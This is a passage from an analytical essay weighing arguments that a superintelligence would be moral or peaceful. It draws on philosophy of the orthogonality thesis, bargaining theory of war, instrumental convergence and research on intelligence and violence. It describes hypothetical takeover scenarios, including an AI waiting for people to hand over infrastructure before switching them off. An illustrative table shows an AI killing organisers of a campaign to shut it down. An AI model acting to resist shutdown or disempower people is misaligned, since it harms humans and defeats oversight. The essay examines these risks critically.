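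Strong internalists usually accept that someone could say stealing is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, but they deny that she is making a genuine moral judgment. In their view, she may mean that stealing is what other people call "wrong", or she may not fully grasp the word. They base this on her lack of motivation, so it doesn't depend on how intelligent she is.

The same goes for a machine. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this but implies that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

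Someone could similarly count a promise as genuine only if the speaker intends to keep it. Everybody who makes a genuine promise would then intend to keep it. But a con man would still say "I promise to pay you back" and disappear with the money, and his victims would be no better off for learning that his promise wasn't genuine.

Dung's reply makes the ambiguity of "know" in premise 1 harder to avoid. If moral knowledge always motivates, premise 2 is true, but we can't assume premise 1, because a machine that can pass any ethics exam may still lack this kind of moral knowledge.

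A believer might answer that a superintelligence would not have this gap in its knowledge, since it would surpass us at nearly everything. That argument works only if the gap would make it worse at other things. Someone with no sense of humour could still learn which jokes make people laugh by studying audiences, and could use that knowledge to run a successful comedy club. A machine could likewise predict which acts people will condemn, and plan around their reactions, without condemning anything itself.

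### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is a good test of whether intelligence can correct a bad goal. Parfit specifies that the man has no false beliefs. When the man chooses a painful operation on a Tuesday, he knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one in pain.

In the 2023 essay that quoted Aaronson on education, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog says that if this man were fully rational, he would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. He thinks a machine far more intelligent than any human would likewise realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, because it would discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones. He grants that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, just as we can imagine a genius who is right about everything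 except evolution, but he doesn't expect a superintelligence to be like either. He is about 85% confident in moral realism, but gives the orthogonality thesis a nearly 50% chance of being true.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect. A genius who rejects evolution will make bad predictions about fossils and bacteria, and those mistakes will give him a reason to change his mind. If Parfit's man is irrational, it is because of what he cares about, and that doesn't make his predictions worse, so he could get much better at prediction without ever noticing a problem. Bentham's Bulldog would have to show that nobody can become extremely good at prediction and planning without also coming to see what is worth wanting, and then wanting it.

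The philosopher Sharon Street describes a more promising way for intelligence to help, which Petersen takes up. She imagines Hortense, who has the same indifference and books a painful operation for a Tuesday, without proper anaesthetic, to save money. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plan against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to take her to the hospital by force. But on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plan. Paying for the anaesthetic would be much simpler, so a good planner with this attitude has a practical reason to act like everyone else.

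But Hortense has this reason only because she will care about the pain when Tuesday comes. Street also describes a person who feels pain on Tuesdays but stays calm about it, and Petersen agrees that this person could coherently be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. A paperclip maximizer resembles him more than Hortense, because it does not expect to be horrified later by what it has done to people, so its present and future selves do not conflict.

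### Whether learning brings morality with it

Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, comes closest to offering such an argument. He suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to ethically relevant things, such as harm, have a common root. If so, trying to remove the ethical part from a highly intelligent system might seriously damage the rest.

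Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. A baby depends on the people around her, so she needs to predict what they will do. To do that, she has to work out what they want and believe, even when it differs from what she does. This also helps her see what would harm them. By their second year, children will try to help a stranger finish a task he is failing at, without being asked or rewarded. At three or four, they will resist an adult's rule if they think it unduly harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. Railton adds that adults seem to make moral judgments with the same network of brain regions they use to imagine the future and understand other minds.

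Railton cites research suggesting that psychopaths, who might seem to be obvious counterexamples, have serious problems with attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves. He admits that Machiavellian people are harder to explain, since they can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time by exploiting others. But he points out that they exploit communities that more cooperative people built, and that no known human community consists mainly of people like them. He also imagines self-driving cars that share their data, which would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data to gain an advantage.

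This is a good reason to expect that a superintelligence that learned from people would understand them, but a weaker reason to expect that it would care about them. A con man also needs to know what his victim wants and believes, and he uses that knowledge to rob him. Railton himself says that an artificial system could model other people's states of mind and also give "intrinsic weight" to their goals. Giving them that weight makes the system moral, and he would have to show that a machine that didn't do so could not learn nearly as much. Babies may simply be born disposed to care about people. A machine that can read almost everything humans have written, and can work with thousands of copies of itself, might not need to belong to a human community.

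Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if we let the machines grow up socially, learning with us. The outcome therefore depends partly on how people raise them. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

### Petersen's case for a superethical machine

Petersen starts with the difficulty of giving a machine any goal. "Maximise paperclips" leaves it unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used. It is also unclear whether an ordinary paperclip still counts once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might want to clip it, into more paperclips. No programmer could answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

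Correcting its own goal can seem impossible for a machine, because it needs a standard to judge the goal by, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Petersen replies that the standard could be coherence, which means making all its goals and beliefs fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. He thinks people often do something like this. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and good cheer to money, we think he has learned something rather than merely swapped one goal for another at random.

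Coherence also has to hold over time. A machine with long-term plans needs its future self to share its goals. Because software is easy to copy and modify, the machine can't sharply distinguish its future self from a separate machine descended from it, so it will want all its successors to share its goals. Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the past. The machine will realise that its designers built it to pursue their goals, just as it builds its successors to pursue its own, and it will consider the designers' wishes when deciding what its goal really is. They presumably wanted paperclips to hold paper together, so it will make useful ones and leave people alive to use them.

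If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted to turn everybody into paperclips, the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and those of the people who shaped her, or eventually anyone else's. It will then have to find a goal that makes the best sense of what everyone wants. Petersen thinks this kind of reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

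Petersen's argument is least convincing when it extends from a machine's successors to its predecessors. A machine has a reason to pass its goals on to its successors, because they will then help to achieve those goals, but it has no similar reason to adopt the goals of its predecessors. Natural selection favoured traits that led people's ancestors to leave many descendants, but people who learn this do not usually stop using contraception. Petersen would have to show that a machine unsure of its goal would use its makers' wishes to decide it, rather than treat those wishes as just another fact about its makers. Designers might be able to build a machine that does this, but then it would behave well because of its design.

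Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical", because his argument depends on many claims that are each plausible but less plausible in combination. The argument also fails for goals simple enough to specify completely. He concedes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if someone could define a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine with the goal of making them could become superintelligent.

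### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky now warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he used to believe something close to the moral argument. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalls arguing in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral. He says his embarrassing error was to take "a mysterious view of morality".

Yudkowsky calls an answer mysterious when it gives a puzzle a name without explaining it. The idea that rightness is something out there that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find and obey is easy to imagine if you don't know what makes an act right, but harder to believe once you try to describe what would happen inside the machine. A process that selects actions leading to paperclips would have to start selecting different ones, and "because they are right" does not explain what would cause the change.

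Yudkowsky's opinion had practical consequences. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he says that he spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, before he recognised that alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers intend) "didn't come free". If he had been right in 1997, hurrying would have made sense, since an earlier superintelligence would have ended a great deal of suffering sooner. His earlier view shows that a person can find the belief convincing after thinking hard about AI, and not only after watching films. The fact that he later changed his mind doesn't show that the belief was wrong.

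### If the moral truth permits killing

Even a superintelligence that found the moral truth and always acted on it might not be peaceful. Most people's moral beliefs permit some killing. For years, Railton has polled his University of Michigan students on "trolley problems", in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Typically, about 80% say you should divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. But about 75% say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although that would also kill one person to save five.

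Railton also asked students whether they approved of programming a self-driving car to swerve into a wall, killing its occupant, to avoid hitting five people. Over several years, the share who approved rose from 35% to 65%. He thinks they may have come to see this as a question about general rules rather than about the character of whoever does the killing. He calls these informal classroom polls only suggestive. But if he is right, people might accept killings by a machine that they would be horrified to see a person commit.

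A machine that tried to stop wars would face similar choices with far more lives at stake. Destroying a missile base with forty soldiers inside might be the only way to save a city. If most of Railton's students are right about the side track, the machine might have to kill the soldiers. If strict pacifism is correct, it would have to leave them alone, and the missiles would hit the city.

The moral truth might also be very different from what people believe. A reader who commented on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* pointed out that if realism is true and our moral beliefs are mistaken, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us. Dung mentions the extreme case, in which human extinction is morally good and a morally adequate superintelligence therefore brings it about. He adds that we probably ought not to resist. That may follow, but people who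 hope a superintelligence will end war also hope humans will survive.

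## Whether self-interest would make a superintelligence peaceful

A superintelligence might avoid violence without caring about moral truth, because fighting is a bad way to get what it wants. Gawdat's minimum energy principle is one version of this argument, based on a general claim about the universe. Stronger versions start instead from the fact that wars destroy things both sides could have used.

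### The case for peace as good business

War wrecks factories and kills the people who could have worked in them, while trade gives each side something it prefers to what it gave up. Kornetzke adds that trading partners don't have to like each other. Plants and the fungi on their roots have exchanged nutrients for hundreds of millions of years because both benefit. He also suggests that a machine obsessed with knowledge would see life on Earth as the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write. He complains that people imagine a superintelligence inventing whatever it needs to defeat governments, but never inventing a way to avoid the conflict.

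The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), argues that humans and machines are suited to different places. People live in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface, while computers do best in a cold vacuum. He adds that people are useful to machines. They already work late into the night to build data centres, make chips and mine rare earths, so a machine that wanted more of these things would be foolish to kill the people who provide them.

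These are good reasons for a machine not to attack people while it needs them or has somewhere better to go. But killing people does not always take many resources. Stock, who doesn't expect AI to exterminate anyone, describes how it could do so if it tired of us. It would wait a century while people handed over their transport, factories and power supply, and then switch itself off. That would involve hardly any fighting, so a machine that wanted to avoid waste could still do it.

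### Why rational enemies sometimes fight

Intelligent people keep starting wars, which is odd if war is so wasteful. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked how two sides could go to war even if both were perfectly rational and took every loss into account.

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, A will win it with probability 0.6, and the war will do 10 worth of damage to each side. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Together they would get only 80 from a territory worth 100, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war. More generally, if p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the damage to each side as fractions of the prize's value, both do better than by fighting when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

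So far the model supports the waste argument. It assumes that the sides can divide the prize, but Fearon thinks they can nearly always find a way to do this, for instance by adding money to the deal. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

The sides may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 60, which is more than the 100 they have to share. Rational people with the same information should agree on the odds, so each side must know something the other doesn't. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them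 this, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

A superintelligence could help a great deal here, because it would estimate the odds better than any general staff. If two governments trusted it, it could study their secret plans and tell them only who would probably win. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, suggests that AI could broker peace treaties, although it says this may be unlikely to succeed. A superintelligence that was itself a party to the dispute would be less helpful, because it would have the same reason to bluff as anyone else and would be better at bluffing.

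### When nobody can make a binding promise

In Fearon's other main explanation, war can start even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose A is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 if B waits. A could then expect 80 from fighting, so it would accept no less in a settlement, and B would get at most 20. B can expect 30 by fighting now. A would gladly promise B 35 to prevent the war, and both would gain if A kept the promise. But once A is stronger, it will do better by breaking the promise, and nobody can stop it. So B attacks, although both sides know the odds, understand each other perfectly and would like to avoid the losses of war.

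This simplifies Fearon's model, in which the sides divide something in every period and A can sometimes buy B off by giving it everything at first. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ever, A's chance of winning rises after one year, and both sides value next year's income at 90% of this year's. The whole stream of income is then worth 1,000, so B can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 from fighting now. If B takes the full 100 this year instead, a war next year would be worth only 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90 to it, so A would need to leave it only 9 a year from then on. The whole deal is worth 100 + 0.9 × 90 = 181 to B, so it still prefers to fight now. Fearon observes that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, rather than a later invasion.

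A large advantage from striking first can have the same effect. If attacking first raised either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, A could expect 65 from a surprise attack and B 45, so no division of 100 would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind surprise attacks and wars against a rising power.

More intelligence would not solve this problem for A and B. A more intelligent B would make the same calculation and attack, and a more intelligent A would foresee the attack and might strike first. They need someone who can enforce the promise. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who need a sheriff because each would happily shoot the other in the back. A superintelligence could enforce promises between two human governments, which is probably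 the model's best support for the hope that superintelligence will end war. But it would need a reason to do so, and nobody could enforce a promise between the superintelligence and humanity.

In that dispute, the machine would be the side growing stronger. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities could rise suddenly and that people would have no good way to measure them, so both of Fearon's explanations would apply. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. The machine would become weaker if it let people keep an off-switch, and people would become weaker if they gave it up.

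Governments could have the same trouble with each other before any superintelligence exists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to build one. The rival could promise not to abuse its new power, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why other countries might not believe such a promise from the United States. The United States might gain more by breaking the promise than it had given up to prove its good faith, and its intentions might change once it could gain overwhelming power.

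### Whether machines could make better promises

Machines might solve this problem in a way that people can't. A machine could make honouring its commitments a final goal, as Bostrom suggests, and let others verify the change. In the example, A could rewrite itself to be content with 65 however strong it became. After inspecting the result, B would have no reason to attack. Two machines that could show each other their workings might therefore avoid wars that two equally rational governments would fight.

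This is a real advantage, but it comes from being able to inspect and alter a mind, so an intelligent machine whose goals nobody could read would not have it. People cannot yet reliably check an AI's goals. Even if two machines could check each other's goals, they might reach a secure agreement that did nothing for humans.

Bargaining could also fail because of when the machines make their commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that make some verifiable commitments early, put off others until they have learned more, and may block themselves from learning what the other side has committed to. If two machines each commit to accept no less than 60 out of 100 before hearing from the other, they won't agree, because both will keep their commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* warns that the losses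 from failed bargaining may become far larger with powerful AI.

### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Fearon's two states are evenly matched enough for war to hurt them both. Suppose instead that A would win with probability 0.99 and that war would cost it only 1 of the 100 at stake. A could expect 98 from fighting, so B could hope for at most 2 in any settlement. A would still rather settle than fight, and B would be wise to accept, but the terms would be close to surrender, like those Colossus offered humanity.

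Goldstein limits his analysis to AI about as powerful as humans because conflict wastes less as the gap in power grows. He compares the extreme case to people stepping on ant-hills. The argument that conflict is wasteful is therefore weakest for superintelligent AI, which it is supposed to reassure us about.

Trade might still protect people if the machine needed them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how long this protection would last with an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Such an AI will give humans at most the share of output it would lose without their cooperation plus the share they could destroy if bargaining failed.

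Suppose people need 20% of all resources to keep working and to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that would lose 60% of its output without them would come out ahead by leaving them that much. If robots later take over most of the work, the AI might lose only 5% without people, plus perhaps another 10% that people could destroy. It would then leave them at most 15%, which is less than the 20% they need.

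The usual economic reply is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Mohseni accepts that people might always contribute something, but argues that their contribution would have to be worth more than the resources needed to keep them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though nobody set out to eliminate them. Partnerships in nature can also end when one partner is no longer needed. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the part of a cell that usually supplies energy, after acquiring another way to do an essential job.

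Mohseni agrees with Kornetzke that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people could leave them as they were. But a machine with an unlimited use for land, energy and materials might outbid people for them, which would be peaceful but could still leave people much worse off.

### What an indifferent machine would stop

A machine that never fought humans would still need a reason to stop them from fighting each other. Self-interest might provide one through instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi needs hardware and electricity, and so does one whose goal is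 to cure malaria. Bostrom says that in many situations such a machine would also have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself.

People with weapons are a potential threat to a superintelligence. The AI that Stock imagines seeks control of all human weapons because people are "always blowing each other up" and a revolt might do some damage. It could be mistaken for a pacifist, as could the paperclip maximizer that ends a war to protect its steel supply.

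The difference would show in the violence it didn't stop. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate pi, and it rates every outcome by how many digits it expects to gain or lose. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Human deaths | Machine's expected loss | Cheapest remedy | Cost of remedy | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that endangers its data centres | 100 million | 300 | Disable the missiles | 5 | Disables them |
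| Massacre in a remote region | 500,000 | 0 | Warn the victims | 0.01 | Nothing |
| Civil war around a chip factory | 20,000 | 20 | Pay both armies to fight elsewhere | 1 | Moves the war |
| Peaceful campaign to switch it off | 0 | 400 | Kill the organisers | 2 | Kills them |

The machine doesn't consider the number of deaths in any of these decisions, and the only people it uses violence against are not violent themselves. It prevents the nuclear war as reliably as a machine that loved people would, but once the missiles no longer work, it lets the two armies go on killing each other with rifles. It doesn't warn the victims of the massacre, though this would take almost no effort, because it would gain nothing by doing so.

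A defender of the waste argument could reply that the world economy is so connected that most wars would harm the machine's interests. That is plausible while the machine depends on human mines, ports and factories, and it might then stop many wars. It would have much less reason to stop a man from beating his wife. Once it had moved to the asteroids, even a nuclear war on Earth might not harm its interests.

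### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Several philosophers think instrumental convergence predicts much less than this. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way.

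Gallow imagines a superintelligence with desires picked at random, and asks which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires and to keep more choices open for later. He finds no such general tendency to survive or acquire resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

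Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual arguments for catastrophe depend on the very strong claim that many intelligent agents would seek power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He thinks AI systems may have similar scruples. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and explained why this would be wrong.

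These criticisms make it less certain that an indifferent machine would attack people, but they don't support the hope that self-interest would make it keep the peace. The machine in the table disables the missiles to protect its hardware. If we can't assume that a superintelligence would protect itself, we can't assume that it would prevent a nuclear war for that reason. Thorstad stays out of the bank because he values things besides money. An AI that behaved like him would also be peaceful because of its values, which skill at planning does not provide.

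The tendency to leave less to chance might lead a machine to prefer a settlement to the gamble of war. But it might also lead the machine to control people closely, since they are unpredictable even in peacetime.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom and his critics. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may have little predictive value, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A machine strong enough to end every human war would probably be such an agent.

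## Whether more intelligent people are less violent

Rafizadeh and Thompson expect a superintelligence to be peaceful because they think the most intelligent people tend to be kind. Unlike the arguments from morality and self-interest, this one starts from a claim about people, which researchers can check. The most thorough research is on violent crime, and it shows that more intelligent people commit less of it on average.

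### Intelligence and violent crime

Sweden used to test the intelligence of nearly every young man when it called him up for military service. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the scores of 700,514 men to court records up to 2009. They counted crimes such as assault, robbery, homicide and threats, but not sexual offences.

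In the researchers' sample of full brothers, 6.6% had a conviction for violence. These men averaged 3.9 on the army's nine-point intelligence scale, and the others averaged 5.2. That difference (d = 0.72) equals about 11 IQ points. In the statistical model, a man with an average score had roughly a 5.5% chance of a conviction, and a man 15 IQ points lower had about an 11% chance.

Low intelligence scores and violence might both result from a disadvantaged childhood. Adjusting for family income, town size and whether the mother was single barely changed the link between them. But when Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, which removes the influence of much that brothers share, the link fell by nearly half, from −0.19 to −0.10 in their model. With the weaker link, scoring 15 points below average raises the chance of a conviction from 5.5% to about 8%.

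Some of that fall comes from errors in the test, which weaken comparisons between brothers more than comparisons between strangers. The researchers calculate that plausible errors would have reduced the link only to between −0.17 and −0.14, so family background probably explains some of the fall too. Comparing brothers also can't rule out traits such as impulsivity as explanations, since these may run in families about as strongly as intelligence does. Courts also convict only people whom the police catch, and the researchers think it likely that less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and do worse under questioning.

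*People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent review that covers other countries and kinds of aggression. Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues analyzed 131 studies with 33,118 participants and found correlations between intelligence and aggression ranging from −0.09 to −0.20. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in aggression that intelligence accounted for, which was about 1% to 4%.

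The link was mainly with reactive violence, in which people lash out because they are frustrated or feel threatened. Romero-Martínez suggests that people with fewer mental resources find it harder to manage stress and settle conflicts by talking, which is plausible. But the concern about a superintelligence is that it would plan its violence, for example by killing people to use their atoms, and the evidence that intelligence reduces planned violence is much weaker.

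More intelligent people don't seem to be less callous either. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combines 143 studies of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), and finds no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of the three. But it finds a small negative correlation between intelligence and the component of psychopathy usually described as impulsive and antisocial. So more intelligent people may control themselves better without caring more about others.

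### Cooperation in repeated games

Experiments on cooperation show more directly how intelligence could make people behave better. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave university students an intelligence test and, two days later, had them play games for money in groups with similar scores. Hardly any of the students they asked afterwards had guessed how the groups were formed.

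The main game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same two students would play another, so a pair played four rounds on average before everyone changed partners.

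Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and will then defect for good. The game lasts four rounds on average, so if you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect from the start, you get 50 points in the first round and 25 in each later round, so you can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. By defecting, you gain 2 points in the first round and lose 23 in every later round.

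Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they gained experience, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring one. The low-scoring students were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement to gain 2 points. Proto and colleagues compare this to forgetting to apply a rule that one knows well. The high-scoring students kept to the arrangement, but they punished defectors at least as readily as the others.

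The higher-scoring students were not simply nicer. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, the expected advantage of cooperating shrank from 67 points to 21, and both groups cooperated little, except in one session of high-scoring students. The groups did about equally well in games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain. When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the groups gave similar answers.

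Intelligence therefore helped these students cooperate when their partners could punish them for defecting. If a partner kept cooperating whatever you did, you would score 200 points by defecting every time and only 192 by cooperating. A superintelligence would be dealing with partners like that if people could neither harm it nor withhold anything it needed.

In the sessions that mixed high and low scorers, the low scorers did better than they had among themselves, and by the end both groups were earning similar amounts, so the cleverer students don't seem to have exploited the others. A believer could cite this result, but the students did not know their partners' scores, whereas a superintelligence would know that its partners were less able. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing the scores reduced cooperation,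 because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a game about coordinating on one of two outcomes, where the stakes were fairly equal, the more intelligent players also tried to force the outcome they preferred.

### Whether reason made the world less violent

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries, and that growing powers of reason are an important cause. European homicide rates fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to about 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. He thinks reason helped by discrediting beliefs that justified violence, such as the belief that Jews poison wells, and by making people compare how they treated others with how they wanted to be treated.

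Pinker connects this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century. An average teenager today would have scored about 130 by the standards of 1910. The gains were mostly in abstract reasoning, which may make it easier to imagine being somebody else. According to Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, Pinker calls the possible result a "moral Flynn effect" and says only that the idea is not crazy. The magazine's writer believes it has happened. He thinks the skill of grouping dogs and rabbits as mammals also helps people see those of other races as people like themselves.

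Many critics doubt that war has declined. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argue that enormous wars are so rare that several decades without one can't establish a trend. This criticism doesn't apply to the fall in homicide, which is well documented, but an explanation based on IQ fits the dates poorly. Most of the fall in homicide happened before 1900. IQ scores were rising during both world wars, and they were still rising when the American murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980. Pinker can reply that literacy and learning spread long before anyone measured IQ, and that he never claimed reason was the only cause.

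It is hard to separate the effect of reason from the other causes Steven Pinker proposes for the decline in violence. A 2013 review of his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* in The New Atlantis lists these as cosmopolitanism, commerce, "feminization" and the state's power to deter violence. The growth of courts and police could explain much of the fall in murder even if nobody had become better at reasoning.

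Even if Pinker is right about history, his argument has conditions that a superintelligence might not meet. He accepts that people can use reason to plan a war as easily as a peace, depending on what they want. He thinks reason favours peace when reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and follow their reasoning. A man who asks his neighbours not to hurt him has to offer them a reason, and that reason will usually apply to how he treats them too, but a machine that nobody could hurt would not need to ask.

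Pinker is also less hopeful about morality than many people who expect a superintelligence to be moral. He thinks humans have probably killed more people in the name of justice, religion and utopia than out of greed or ambition. If so, a very powerful mind with strong moral convictions could be dangerous unless those convictions were right.

### The Nuremberg defendants and the ethics professors

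Few people have been responsible for more deaths than the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg, and most of them were highly intelligent. The American prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave them IQ tests, which The Vintage News (2016) says were a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue. Famous Trials gives scores for 21 defendants, ranging from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an anti-Semitic newspaper, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. The scores average 128, compared with 100 for the general population.

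The tribunal acquitted Schacht, who had spent ten months of 1944 in a concentration camp under suspicion of plotting against Hitler. The three men it acquitted had an average IQ of about 136, and the eleven on the list whom it sentenced to death averaged about 126. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupied Netherlands and was hanged, scored 141. The difference in averages is at most a faint sign that the more intelligent defendants were less violent, because three acquittals are far too few to show it.

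These scores show that someone with an IQ of 130 can organise mass murder. They don't show that intelligent people are more likely to become Nazis, because running a ministry or a navy takes ability, and the leaders of most governments would probably score well above average. The crime figures also leave out the kind of violence that intelligent people are best placed to commit. A Swedish court register includes a conscript who breaks somebody's jaw in a bar, but normally not a minister who starts a war.

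A different test is whether people who know a lot about morality behave better. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared ethics professors with other philosophers on 17 measures of conduct, including voting, paying conference fees and answering emails that appeared to come from students. Across more than 18,000 observations, the ethicists behaved badly in 20.8% of cases and the other philosophers in 21.1%. Among philosophy books that were off the shelf in university libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing, compared with 5.7% of the others.

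The ethicists did hold stricter views. In the survey, 60% of them rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the other philosophers (33%) and not reliably less than the professors in other subjects (45%). Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, though this time they reported eating less meat.

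None of this concerns violence, and leaving a cup behind in a conference room is a minor offense. Both groups were also professors, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of intelligence. It is more relevant to whether knowing what is right leads people to do it. In this case, a career spent studying morality made no measurable difference to conduct.

### Whether the pattern carries over to machines

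More intelligent people tend to be less violent, but the link is modest. In an online debate about the orthogonality thesis, one participant argued against extending this link to superintelligence by comparing it to rocket safety. Big rockets such as the Saturn V have tended to blow up less often than the small ones that new companies build, but that doesn't mean a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V must be safe.

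His opponent answered that big rockets are safer because their builders spend more on testing, since an explosion would cost more. Nobody tests clever brains more carefully than other brains, so testing can't explain why clever people are less violent. He thought that anyone who believes intelligence and goals are independent in machines should explain why they apparently aren't in people.

That is a fair demand, even though the orthogonality thesis allows for such a correlation. The evidence on crime and cooperation suggests a partial answer. Nearly everyone has some sympathy for others, grew up among people who punished hitting, and fears prison and disgrace. A man who wants to punch somebody in a bar therefore usually has several reasons not to, and intelligence helps him remember them in time. This would explain why more intelligent people commit less impulsive violence but are no less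 callous, and why the more intelligent students cooperated mainly when they had enough to gain from future cooperation.

If this explanation is right, the link depends on sympathy and fear of punishment, which intelligence does not supply. A machine that felt neither would have no such reasons to remember. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a related point, describing morality as "what being a social species feels like from the inside". He asks whether an AI would belong to a social species at all, and whether it would count humans as part of its group. The link might carry over to a machine that had acquired something like human sympathy, since greater intelligence could help it act on that sympathy more consistently.

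The gap between a superintelligence and a human would also be much wider than the gap between a clever person and an average one. The gap between people and other animals may be a better guide, and it is less encouraging. People are far more intelligent than pigs and cows, can understand that these animals suffer, and have little to fear from them, yet they kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year. Many of the ethics professors who thought this was wrong still ate meat.

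## Whether more capable AI systems are more peaceful

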